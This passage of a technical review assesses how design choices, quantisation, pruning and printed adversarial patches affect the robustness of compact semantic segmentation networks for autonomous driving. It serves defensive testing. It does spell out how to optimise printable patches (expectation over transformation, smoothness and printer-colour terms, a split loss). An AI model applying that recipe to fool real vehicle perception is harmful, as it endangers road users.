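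Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report a much larger gain. On CIFAR-10, their changes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 11.7% to 61.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.4%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 5.7%, compared with 42.1% after adversarial training. On the larger images of TinyImagenet, clean accuracy dropped by 18 points. In most of their tests, changing the first two or three of five blocks gave nearly all the benefit, which fits the idea that early downsampling matters most.

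Unlike the other team, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba also altered the network's non-linear step, the ReLU, which normally sets negative values to zero. Their version adds a constant to each channel so that at least 60% of its values pass through. On ResNet-50, blurring without this change did significantly worse, so aliasing in the strided layers probably explains only part of the gain. Their PGD attacks used at most 20 steps. They rule out gradient masking because every operation in the network is differentiable, but differentiable networks can still have uninformative gradients.

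Removing aliasing looks more useful in combination with adversarial training. Single-step adversarial training takes little compute but, as Kurakin and colleagues found, protects poorly against iterative attacks. After such training, Grabinski and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 variant scored 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The same training gave 36.7% with their pooling but only 0.1% with an older method that blurs before pooling, so the choice of filter matters. *Aliasing in Convnets* (2025) takes a theoretical approach and derives two training objectives that suppress aliasing in strided layers.

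None of these experiments used segmentation networks, which also have to upsample their coarse feature maps. Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2023), in *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*, studied that step in a U-shaped segmentation network on PASCAL VOC. They kept the backbone fixed and enlarged the upsampling kernels from 2 × 2 to 11 × 11, with a 3 × 3 kernel alongside. Clean mIoU rose from 78.3% to 79.3%. Under SegPGD at 8/255, mIoU rose from 23.1% to 27.5% after 3 attack steps, but only from 5.5% to 7.1% after 20.

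With 2 × 2 upsampling kernels, using larger kernels elsewhere in the decoder lowered the score after 20 attack steps from 5.5% to 2.2%. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters made the network more vulnerable, but they also changed the normalisation and layout of those blocks. Their results give no reason to think that a small decoder is a weakness, and better upsampling has only a small effect under a long attack.

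### Separable and narrow layers

Depthwise-separable convolutions and narrow layers could each make a network fragile by leaving it with fewer redundant features. Ribeiro and Schön found that redundant channels help a network tell frequencies apart, so a narrow first layer might make an attacker's fine pattern harder to distinguish from real coarse structure. They didn't test attacks, so the link to robustness is conjecture. A low-compute test would be to train ENet twice, with 16 and 32 channels in its first block, and attack both versions.

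The most direct comparison of backbones is weak. In *Multiclass ASMA vs Targeted PGD Attack in Image Segmentation*, Vo, Xie and Patel (2022) attacked DeepLabV3 with two different backbones, ResNet-50 and the compact MobileNetV3, which uses separable layers. After targeted PGD, the IoU between the attacked and original predictions was 14.9% for MobileNetV3 and 15.8% for ResNet-50. They tested only a small batch of images, and their perturbation limit of 0.1 appears to mean a tenth of the pixel range, or about 25/255. Almost every network fails at that budget, so near-equal scores don't show that the backbones are equally robust. For the same reason, the SegTrans attacks computed on a matching backbone can't separate MobileNet from ResNet.

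The backbones differ more clearly in tests with natural image noise. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019) compared backbones within DeepLabv3+. MobileNetV2 performed significantly worse under noise than most other networks, as did ICNet, although MobileNetV2 handled realistic blur well. Separable convolutions can't be the whole reason for MobileNetV2's trouble with noise, because Xception-71, the most robust backbone in the comparison, is also built from them. MobileNetV2's small size or narrow layers are at least as likely a cause.

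Su and colleagues found that a MobileNet was among the most vulnerable of 18 classifiers, but this result has the same limitation, because their MobileNets differed from the other networks in much more than the type of convolution. There is some reason to test MobileNet-type backbones with particular care, but not enough to reject a network because it uses separable layers.

### How far the damage spreads

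A patch can change a label only if the network passes information from the patch to the labelled pixel. The receptive field of an output is the set of input pixels that can affect it. For a stack of convolutions with kernel widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, …, its width is

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

This is why the receptive field in Xu and colleagues' three-layer toy network covers 7 inputs without strides (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) and 15 with a stride of 2 in each layer (1 + 2 + 4 + 8). Early downsampling therefore widens the receptive field as well as saving computation.

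The effective receptive field accounts for the fact that most pixels in the receptive field have very little influence. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, measured it by computing the gradient of the central pixel's class scores with respect to every input pixel, then averaging over 1,000 images. Where the gradient is close to zero, a small change to the input pixel barely affects the central pixel's label.

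Compact networks often add a step that gathers context from the whole image. BiSeNet uses global average pooling, which gives every position equal weight. A patch covering 1.9% of the image supplies about 1.9% of the values averaged, so it needs extreme feature values to have much effect on distant parts of the image.

Attention, the mechanism transformers use, calculates its weights from the image. Each position gets a score, and its weight is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all positions. If all 2,048 scores are equal, each position gets a weight of 0.05%. If an attacker then raises one score by 8, that position's weight rises to e⁸ / (e⁸ + 2,047), or 59%, so one small region can dominate the features everywhere else.

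Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether attackers can exploit context. They perturbed only static parts of Cityscapes scenes (1,024 × 512 pixels), such as road and buildings, to try to make the network relabel vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background class. They then kept the perturbation a minimum distance from every moving object. The table shows the percentage of targeted pixels that took the attacker's label. The attack stopped once this reached 90%.

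| Network | Context step | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | none | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| PSPNet | pooling over regions of several sizes | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| DANet | attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSANet | learned links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because all four networks use the same ResNet backbone. The context step greatly extends the attacker's reach, even when it uses only pooling. FCN is more resistant but less accurate, scoring 66% on clean images compared with 73% for PSPNet.

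However, the perturbations in the table could cover larger areas than a roadside attacker could. Nakka and Salzmann also trained a universal pattern for the centre of the image. When it covered 2.3% of the image, it changed 4% of FCN's labels, 11% of PSPNet's and 60% of PSANet's. When it covered 9%, it changed 18%, 83% and 90%. A pooling network such as PSPNet can therefore look fairly safe in a test with a small patch but fail badly with a larger one.

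Yuan and colleagues placed a 150 × 150 pixel patch in the bottom-right corner of ADE20K images and tried to replace every label in the scene with a class that wasn't there. They measured success as the overlap between the prediction and the attacker's chosen labels. With the same segmentation head, UPerNet, the attack scored 5.9% on ConvNeXt (a convolutional backbone), 20.8% on Swin (a transformer with local attention) and 79.2% on DeiT (a transformer with global attention). Adding global attention to a convolutional ResNet-50 raised the score to 40.4%, compared with 7.0% for FCN on ResNet-101.

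They then changed the attention step, capping the largest weight any position can receive and dropping some weights at random. This lowered the attack's score by an average of about 20 points for networks with global attention and 10 for those with local attention, so attention is very likely a cause of the spread. However, the scores for convolutional networks may be too low, because Yuan and colleagues used the DAG attack, which missed most of one network's weakness in Halmosi and colleagues' tests.

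### Whether a compact network confines it

Neither of these studies tested the usual real-time networks. Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2025) tested them on Cityscapes in *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions*. They perturbed a square in the centre of the image and measured accuracy outside it. One perturbation rarely changes the prediction for every vulnerable pixel, so they attacked three times, aiming each new attack at the pixels that were still correct. They counted a pixel as lost if any of the attacks changed its prediction.

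With a square of 100 × 100 pixels, SegFormer's accuracy outside the square fell from 73% to 25% at a perturbation size of 16/255 and to 17% at 32/255. Convolutional networks generally did much better, including DeepLabV3 on MobileNet, DDRNet-23 and the large BiSeNet on ResNet-101, though PSPNet's accuracy dropped sharply once the square grew to 200 × 200. The measured damage is larger than any single image would cause, because the method adds up errors from several perturbations. On SegFormer, the share of accuracy lost rose from about 60% with one attack to 95% with five.

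This test used the two smallest SegFormers, which have few enough parameters to count as compact. So a compact network with global attention can spread the damage across the whole scene, while a much larger convolutional network may keep it local.

Compact convolutional networks are not purely local either. ICNet, BiSeNet, DDRNet and PIDNet all pool context over large parts of the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also covered randomly chosen squares, about half of each image, with strong random noise and measured accuracy on the untouched half:

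| Network | Clean image | Untouched half of the noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3% | 73.0% |
| BiSeNet on ResNet-18 | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| DDRNet-23-slim | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| DeepLabV3 on ResNet | 80.6% | 58.1% |
| DeepLabV3 on MobileNet | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| PIDNet-S | 80.0% | 52.8% |
| ICNet | 72.7% | 47.8% |

With squares of random noise in the image, PIDNet-S lost 27 points on the pixels outside them. SegFormer did best, and the ranking was almost the reverse of the one under attack, so random noise tests are a bad way to predict which network will confine the effect of an adversarial patch. One likely reason for SegFormer's result is that attention can shift weight away from the noisy squares, whereas pooling averages them in. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also found that networks with transformer backbones coped significantly better with natural corruptions.

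Context can also matter when the perturbation covers the whole image. Arnab and colleagues tested Dilated-Net with and without its context module, which widens the receptive field. The module raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered the IoU ratio on Cityscapes at every perturbation budget. The effect was far smaller than in the tests with local perturbations, presumably because the attacker can change every object directly.

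### Using comparisons that change several parts

A designer can use a comparison of two published networks to choose between them, provided the attack was strong enough. Attributing the result to one component is much riskier. For example, BiSeNetV1 and BiSeNetV2 both use global pooling, but BiSeNetV2 fell to 30% mIoU under a patch made for it, while BiSeNetV1 lost only about 6 points under its own patch, so global pooling alone does not explain the difference.

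The best-supported inference is that global context, and attention in particular, lets a local disturbance spread. Several teams found this with different networks, and two of them held the backbone or head fixed. This favours a convolutional network without global attention if printed patches are the main concern, but such a network may be the wrong choice if sensor noise or dirt on the lens matters more. The evidence on residual links, scale cascades and separable layers is too mixed to guide the choice of network.

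Developers can get better evidence from their own network, because retraining a compact network takes relatively little compute. They can train it with and without one part, keeping the data, schedule and image size the same, and repeat each version with a few random seeds, since differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Global context is the obvious part to test first. In BiSeNet, the pooling and attention steps together add 4 points of clean mIoU, so removing them would probably lose roughly that much. Repeating Nakka and Salzmann's distance test on both versions would show how much closer to a pedestrian an attacker has to place the perturbation when global context is removed.

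## Compressing the network for the chip: quantisation and pruning

Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, but chips for small devices run fastest on 8-bit integers, and some support only those. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno et al., 2026) lists Google's Coral Edge TPU and Qualcomm's Hexagon processor among the accelerators that run only quantised networks. Even a network designed to be small therefore usually changes between training and use in a vehicle, and its robustness may change too.

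### From trained weights to a program for the chip

Quantisation replaces each weight, and usually each activation (a value that one layer passes to the next), with a small integer. With 8 bits, a value x becomes

q = clip( round(x / s) + z, −128, 127 )

and the network then computes as if the value were

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The scale s is the gap between neighbouring representable values, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents the real value 0. Clipping replaces results below −128 with −128 and results above 127 with 127.

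If the activations in one layer run from 0 to 6, then s is 6/255, or about 0.0235, and z is −128. Activations of 1.01 and 1.02 both become −85, which stands for 1.012, so the difference between them disappears. An activation of 1.03 becomes −84, which stands for 1.035, so the step from 1.02 to 1.03 more than doubles. Rounding can therefore erase or enlarge the effect of a perturbation, depending on where the values lie relative to the rounding boundaries.

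Developers choose s and z in one of two ways. In post-training quantisation, they run sample images through the trained network, record the range of values in each layer, and fit the scale to that range. In quantisation-aware training, they include the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it. They ignore the rounding on the backward pass, as attackers do against defences that use rounding.

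Pruning removes weights. The simplest method sets the weights with the smallest magnitudes to zero and then trains the network a little longer to recover its accuracy. Most chips still multiply by those zeros, so developers who need speed often remove whole channels instead.

Finally, a compiler such as NVIDIA's TensorRT merges layers, picks the arithmetic for each one, and produces a program for a particular chip. One quantised network is Qualcomm's *FFNet-54S-Quantized*, a Cityscapes network whose 18.0 million parameters take up 17.5 MB, or about one byte each. As 32-bit numbers they would need 72 MB.

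### What 8-bit input removes

For a camera image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the scale s is 1 and the zero point z is −128, so the network stores a pixel value of 120 as −8. If an attacker adds 0.25 to that pixel, the network still stores it as −8, because rounding removes the change. If the attacker adds 4, the network stores 124 as −4, which preserves the full change.

Arnab and colleagues attacked networks with perturbations of at most 0.25/255, without rounding the images. They report that every network lost at least 9% of its clean IoU, which is slightly too strong, because targeted attacks on PASCAL VOC reduced the IoU of several networks by only 3% to 8%. On Cityscapes the losses were 13% to 28%, with ENet falling from 53.4% to 39.6% under FGSM. Rounding the attacked images to whole-number pixel values would have undone all of this damage.

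Rounding inputs to whole numbers is not much of a defence. Cameras normally output whole numbers, so a 32-bit network gets the same benefit, and the attacker only has to raise the perturbation budget to 1/255, which was enough to reduce an ordinary PSPNet's score to zero. Halmosi and colleagues found that a normally trained network withstood only budgets below 0.25/255, while two networks trained on a mix of clean and perturbed images withstood budgets up to just under 0.5/255. They regard the difference as practically insignificant because both limits are smaller than one colour level.

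Fractional changes to pixel values can also reappear inside the vehicle when software shrinks the frame. If the software halves the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, an attacker who raises one pixel in a block by 1 raises the average by 0.25. A network with floating-point input receives that change, but rounding to 8-bit input may remove it.

*TREND* (2020) tested image classifiers and found that rounding the input much more coarsely, to only 1 or 2 bits, made transfer attacks much less successful. But 2 bits leave four brightness levels per colour, 85 apart on the 0–255 scale, which would probably blur many of the edges that a segmentation network relies on.

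### Why attacks on 8-bit networks often fail

Rounding inside the network is harder to judge. No published study appears to have attacked an 8-bit semantic segmentation network and compared it with its full-precision parent. **The evidence on quantisation below comes almost entirely from classifiers.**

Early studies reached different conclusions. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, concluded that quantisation offers no robust protection and causes severe gradient masking. Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, found that quantisation could improve or reduce robustness, depending on attack strength.

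In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) make the most detailed case that quantisation can improve robustness. They quantised three small microcontroller classifiers after training and tested them against ten attacks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the 8-bit network scored 87.5% on clean images and the 32-bit original scored 88.3%. The last column is empty for attacks that need exact gradients, which the 8-bit format does not provide.

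| Attack | 32-bit parent | 8-bit network, attack made on parent | 8-bit network, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (random squares, limit per pixel) | 6.1% | 29.9% | 82.3% |
| ZOO (estimates gradients from scores) | 24.7% | 39.6% | 87.5% |
| Boundary (uses only the final label) | 7.7% | 69.7% | 6.5% |
| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change) | 6.6% | 78.4% | – |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | 9.8% | – |

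Costa and Pinto attribute the 8-bit network's apparent near-immunity in the first two rows of the last column to gradient masking. ZOO makes small changes to a pixel and measures how the scores change, but here rounding removed those changes. The attack therefore never altered the images, and the 87.5% is the clean accuracy. The Square attack had a similar problem, since squares made on the parent did far more damage to the 8-bit network than squares made on the 8-bit network itself. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients numerically, 88% of the values were zero for the 8-bit network and 70% for its parent.

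They also argue that quantisation brings a real gain, because it moves images further from the boundary between classes. Their evidence is that the Boundary attack needed a total change about seven times as large to fool the 8-bit network as to fool its parent (1.38 against 0.19, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes). But the AutoAttack perturbations made on the parent averaged only 0.17 and still brought the 8-bit network down to 9.8%, so most images must lie much closer to a boundary than 1.38. The Boundary attack probably missed these smaller changes because the 8-bit network's output changes in steps, which makes it harder to search.

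In the transfer column, many DeepFool images fail against the quantised network because the attack stops as soon as it crosses the parent's class boundary. Quantisation shifts that boundary slightly, which puts those images back on the correct side. AutoAttack made changes about twice as large, and most of its images still fooled the quantised network. A weak transfer result may therefore mean only that the attack stopped too early.

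### Attacks that carry over

Huckelberry and colleagues got around the missing gradients by copying the network. They assumed an attacker who can feed images into the device and see only the predicted label. They used the target network's predictions to label 50,000 training images, then trained an ordinary 32-bit network on those labels. The copy agreed with the target on 82% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images. PGD perturbations computed on a copy, at a budget of 8/255, cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% and the 32-bit version's from 84.8% to 40.2%. Collecting the labels from a microcontroller would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the board.

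They conclude that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. Their figures fit a simpler reading, in which the attack lowers accuracy almost equally in both versions of the network, while several older attacks work well on 32-bit networks but fail on 8-bit ones. On a second task, deciding whether a person is in the picture, the best version of the attack lowered 8-bit accuracy by only 12.7 points, so copying doesn't always work this well.

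An attacker may not need to know how many bits the target network uses. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that perturbations computed on a network with extremely few bits transferred better between different classifier designs.

The closest look at precision itself comes from a different field. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks that infer which movement a person is imagining from electrodes on the scalp. Such signals have little in common with street scenes, so the result bears only on what compression does to a small convolutional network. The comparison is unusually careful, with nine subjects, three training runs per network, and PGD with 20 steps and five restarts. The figures are for a network called EEGNet:

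| Version | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 8-bit, quantised after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8-bit, quantisation-aware training | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| Half of the weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of the weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Quantisation made a negligible difference. A second network also scored about 42% under attack at either precision. Attacks computed on the 32-bit EEGNet did 99.4% as much damage to the version quantised after training as attacks computed on that version itself, so there is no sign of gradient masking. The quantised version's gradients also pointed in almost the same direction as the 32-bit network's, with a cosine similarity of 0.998. Costa and Pinto report a similarity of 0.00 for two of their three classifiers, even at 16 bits. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that PGD images made on the 32-bit CIFAR-10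 network worked equally well on the 16-bit one. A problem in the conversion back to floating point may explain the discrepancy.

These 8-bit networks were simulations that used floating-point arithmetic to imitate the rounding. To check them, Rehman and Shafique compiled the networks with TensorRT and ran them on a Jetson Orin Nano, a type of board used in small robots. The compiled networks gave the same answer as the simulations in 95% to 98% of cases, with and without an attack. The test was not fully 8-bit, though, because the compiler was allowed to use 32-bit arithmetic and did so for one of EEGNet's convolutions. Converting between formats also made EEGNet twice as slow.

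Agreement of 98% would be less reassuring for segmentation, where the location of the disagreements also matters. If a compiled network disagreed with its simulation on 2% of the pixels in a Cityscapes frame, the two would differ on about 42,000 pixels, twelve times the area of a distant pedestrian covering 3,500 pixels.

### Patches on quantised networks

A patch changes its pixels by large amounts, so rounding should affect it less. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, trained patches on 32-bit classifiers and tested them on quantised versions of the same networks. The table shows how often one type of patch, called LAVAN, succeeded:

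| Classifier | Images | 32-bit | 8-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 74.2% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 89.1% | 60.1% | 50.7% |
| Swin-S (a transformer) | ImageNet | 91.8% | 62.1% | – |

They conclude that quantisation fails to stop patches, which is fair, since a 60% success rate is still very high. But the 29-point fall at 8 bits is not negligible. Clipping of extreme activations doesn't seem to explain the fall, because a calibration method that clips more of them gave Swin-S no extra protection.

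Part of the fall probably comes from training the patch on the full-precision network rather than the quantised one. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) attacked a small vision network for a flying robot. A patch computed with the quantised weights was 12% more effective on the quantised network than one computed with the full-precision weights.

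Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025), in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, extended the work to more patches and networks. A patch trained on a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled an 8-bit ResNet-56 79.6% of the time. Patches should not be expected to transfer this easily between segmentation designs, because those trained on one PIDNet barely affected the others.

The 2025 study also ran PGD with 20 steps at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. Accuracy under this attack was 3.2% for the 32-bit classifier, 8.3% for the version quantised after training, and 52.6% for the version with quantisation-aware training. Doubling the budget from 0.015 to 0.03 reduced the last network's accuracy by only 6 points, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Without a transfer attack from the 32-bit network, its higher accuracy can't safely be attributed to quantisation.

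### Quantising a hardened network

Quantisation may also weaken an adversarially trained network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) found that classifiers trained this way are vulnerable to quantisation errors. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) recovered the lost robustness by carefully choosing the quantisation settings.

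Guesmi and colleagues (2025) found that quantising a hardened classifier after training lowered its accuracy under attack from 74.5% to 62.9%, while quantisation-aware training lowered it only to 68.6%. Clean accuracy fell by similar amounts, so quantisation seems to have damaged the network generally rather than its robustness in particular. Developers should still repeat the attacks after quantising a hardened network.

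### Pruning

Researchers have directly attacked pruned segmentation networks in two published tests, neither of which used a real-time design. Song and colleagues pruned DeepLabV3+ by 0% to 90% and attacked it on PASCAL VOC with SegTrans perturbations, which they computed on another network. As they pruned more, the clean score fell gradually, while the score under attack barely changed. At 70% pruning, the clean score had dropped considerably, and the network scored 8.55% mIoU under attack.

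*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) pruned SAM3 and SAM3.1, large models that segment whatever object the user names. Pruning them by 60% cut the clean score from about 70% to under 5%, and the score under attack stayed near zero throughout. This rules out heavy pruning as a defence, but it is weak evidence of how pruning affects robustness, because the pruned models could barely segment clean images.

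Classifier studies appear to conflict on whether pruning improves robustness. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) found that it had no significant effect. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) presented pruning as a possible defence, but the gains were against single-step perturbations made on a different network. When the attacker used the pruned network itself, accuracy stayed below 30%.

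The EEGNet results reconcile the two. Pruning half of the weights left accuracy under a direct attack unchanged, but perturbations computed on the 32-bit parent did 96.3% as much damage to the pruned network as direct ones. Perturbations computed on the pruned network did 92.8% as much damage to the parent as direct ones. Pruning slightly changes the gradients' direction, which makes transfer a little harder but doesn't help against an attacker who has the pruned weights. The version with 70% of its weights pruned kept 92% of its clean accuracy under attack, but it performed at chance level on the four-class task.

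### Testing the compiled network and its parent

A developer who tests only the original 32-bit network can miss failures that compression creates. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) describes an attack that searches for a perturbation that fools the compressed classifier but not the original, so anyone who checks a suspicious image on the original network sees nothing wrong. An attacker who has only the compressed network can still do this by training a full-precision copy to imitate it. Testing only the compiled network is also risky, because an attack can fail simply because it has no usable gradients.

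Testers should score every attack on the compiled network running on the device. They should compute one set of perturbations on the 32-bit parent, a second on a simulation of the quantised network, ignoring the rounding on the backward pass, and a third on the two networks together. They should then round each attacked image to whole pixel values, run it on the device and on the parent, and keep the most damaging result for each network.

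A gradient-free attack such as Square is also worth running directly on the device for a few images. At 30 frames per second, 5,000 queries take less than three minutes per image. A new compiler version, calibration set or chip can change the rounding, so any of these is a reason to rerun the tests.

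## Testing against printed patches in the road scene

An attacker at the roadside can alter the network's input only by placing a pattern in the scene, and printing, daylight, distance and the camera may each weaken that pattern before the network processes it. The most thorough tests of printed patches on compact segmentation networks come from a group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, which tried patches on Cityscapes images, in a driving simulator and on a real street. The group began with *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) then added pairs of patches and attacks on particular classes.

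### Making a patch that works from many viewpoints

A patch optimised for one position and one brightness can rely on details that vanish as soon as the car moves. Patch designers therefore average the loss over many images and many random ways of seeing the patch, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They look for the patch δ that maximises

average over x and t of L( f(x with t(δ) pasted in), y )

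where x is a street image, y its correct labels, f the network and t a random change to the patch. For Cityscapes, the Sant'Anna group proceeded as follows:

1. Take an image from a set of 250 training images.
2. Add random noise to the patch, scale it to between 80% and 120% of its size, and shift it from the centre of the image by up to half its own width and height.
3. Paste it in, run the network, and compute the loss on the pixels outside the patch.
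4. Use the gradient to update the patch, and clip any value that no longer fits the pixel range.
5. Repeat for 200 passes over the training images, then test the finished patch on all 500 validation images.

In the simulator, the group also varied the patch's brightness and contrast by up to 10% of the pixel range.

The random changes should act on the patch itself. Shekhar and colleagues also describe their method as EOT, but they scale, crop and flip the street image first and then paste an unaltered patch in the centre. Their patches were never optimised for other sizes or brightness levels, so a printed copy might have no effect. Aggarwal and colleagues did vary the scale, rotation and position of OmniPatch, but left physical tests to future work.

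Two more terms can prepare a patch for printing. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”*, define a smoothness term that adds up the squared differences between neighbouring patch pixels:

L_S = Σ [ (δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ)² ]

A sudden jump of 0.5 between two neighbours adds 0.25. The same change spread over ten steps of 0.05 adds only 0.025, so the optimiser prefers gradual transitions, which survive blur better. The printability term multiplies a pixel's distances to all the colours the printer can produce:

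L_N(p) = Π ‖p − c‖ over all printable colours c

It is zero when the pixel matches any of these colours exactly.

The adversarial loss tends to grow during optimisation and would outweigh the other terms, so Nesti and colleagues rescaled each term's gradient to the same length before applying the weights. They gave the adversarial loss a weight of 1 and smoothness 0.1, and set printability to 0 because they found it wasn't strictly needed. The optimisation therefore didn't restrict their printed poster to colours the printer could reproduce.

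Later work suggests that this made the test weaker than necessary. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then optimised patches for vehicle roofs using either the measured colours or an idealised set. In simulated aerial images, the measured colours raised the average success rate from 10.6% to 14.7% against the compact transformer SegFormer-B0, and from 65.5% to 77.5% against DeepLabV3. On three of the other four ordinary segmentation networks, the difference was indistinguishable from chance or nearly so. An attacker who measures the printer's colours can therefore avoid unprintable ones without necessarily weakening the patch.

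A patch hides whatever is behind it, so Rossolini and colleagues exclude the pixels it covers from the Cityscapes score. They also compare each optimised patch with a random pattern of the same size, because any large object in the middle of the picture can change the predicted labels around it.

### A loss that separates correct pixels from wrong ones

Plain cross-entropy has the same weakness for patches as for perturbations of the whole image: pixels that are already wrong dominate the gradient. The Sant'Anna group splits the pixels outside the patch into those the network still labels correctly and those it gets wrong. It computes one gradient for each set, g_c and g_w, and moves the patch in the direction

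γ · g_c / ‖g_c‖ + (1 − γ) · g_w / ‖g_w‖

where γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. (The text of both papers describes the first set as the misclassified pixels, but the formula sums over the correct ones.)

Dividing each gradient by its length keeps the larger one from dominating. If 90% of the pixels are still correct, the correct pixels get a weight of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.1. Once only 40% are correct, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the attack focuses more on preserving existing errors. SegPGD shifts its weights similarly, but according to the number of steps taken rather than the share of pixels already wrong. Shekhar and colleagues simplify the idea by using only the correct pixels throughout.

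With this split, the new loss levelled off after about 25 passes for a 200 × 400 patch on ICNet. Cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours. A tester who used cross-entropy and stopped early would have overestimated ICNet's robustness.

### How much accuracy the networks lost

The Sant'Anna group tested ICNet, the small version of BiSeNet, and DDRNet-23-slim. The table shows mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images, first with random patches and then with optimised ones. Each pair of patches covers about the same total area as the single patch above it.

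| Patches (height × width in pixels) | Share of frame | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 150 × 300 | 2.1% | 76% → 62% | 67% → 48% | 77% → 70% |
| Two, 106 × 212 | 2.1% | 74% → 49% | 64% → 50% | 75% → 60% |
| One, 200 × 400 | 3.8% | 75% → 55% | 67% → 32% | 77% → 63% |
| Two, 141 × 282 | 3.8% | 72% → 38% | 63% → 45% | 73% → 55% |
| One, 300 × 600 | 8.6% | 75% → 43% | 65% → 22% | 76% → 53% |
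| Two, 212 × 424 | 8.6% | 68% → 21% | 60% → 20% | 72% → 35% |

DDRNet was the most robust to a single patch at every size, and BiSeNet was the least. Splitting the same area between two patches did much more damage to ICNet and DDRNet at every size. Part of the extra damage comes from having two objects in the scene, since two random patches also did more damage than one. Relative to random patches, splitting the largest patch raised ICNet's loss from 32 points to 47 and DDRNet's from 23 to 37, while BiSeNet's fell slightly from 43 to 40. Rossolini and colleagues suggest that the size of each patch matters more for BiSeNet than the number of patches.

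ICNet's result needs the same caution as the suspiciously high PIDNet scores. The network scored 78% on clean images here, ten points more than Zhao and colleagues measured on the same validation set, so the weights the group downloaded had probably been trained on those images too.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* also includes PSPNet with a large ResNet-101 backbone. Its scores are lower than those above, apparently because they count the pixels under the patch, so they are comparable only with each other:

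| Single patch | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet | PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 × 300 | 70% → 58% | 63% → 45% | 73% → 65% | 76% → 42% |
| 200 × 400 | 67% → 50% | 61% → 29% | 71% → 59% | 73% → 23% |
| 300 × 600 | 60% → 38% | 54% → 19% | 65% → 45% | 67% → 1% |

At every patch size, PSPNet was the most accurate of the four networks with a random patch and the least accurate with an optimised one. The largest optimised patch left it with almost no correct labels, while DDRNet kept more than two thirds of its score. Switching from a compact network to PSPNet for protection against optimised patches would therefore have made the system more vulnerable to them.

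PSPNet's weakness fits Nakka and Salzmann's finding that its context step lets an attack affect more distant parts of the image. But PSPNet is only one large network, and the four networks differ in much more than size.

### Each network fails on different classes

A drop in mIoU doesn't show which objects the network missed, so Rossolini and colleagues optimised patches to make one class disappear from its output. In one attack, they tried to make the network label all road as sidewalk. In the others, they tried to make it give each pixel of the attacked class the label of the nearest pixel of another class, so that a pedestrian in front of a building would be labelled as building.

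The patch has to change the chosen pixels and leave the rest alone. The group found this very difficult with one patch and used two, with a total area equal to one 300 × 600 patch. The table shows the IoU of the attacked class before and after optimisation, averaged over 100 attacks, each fitted to a single image:

| Attack fitted to one image | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
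| Sidewalk to nearest class | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.08 |
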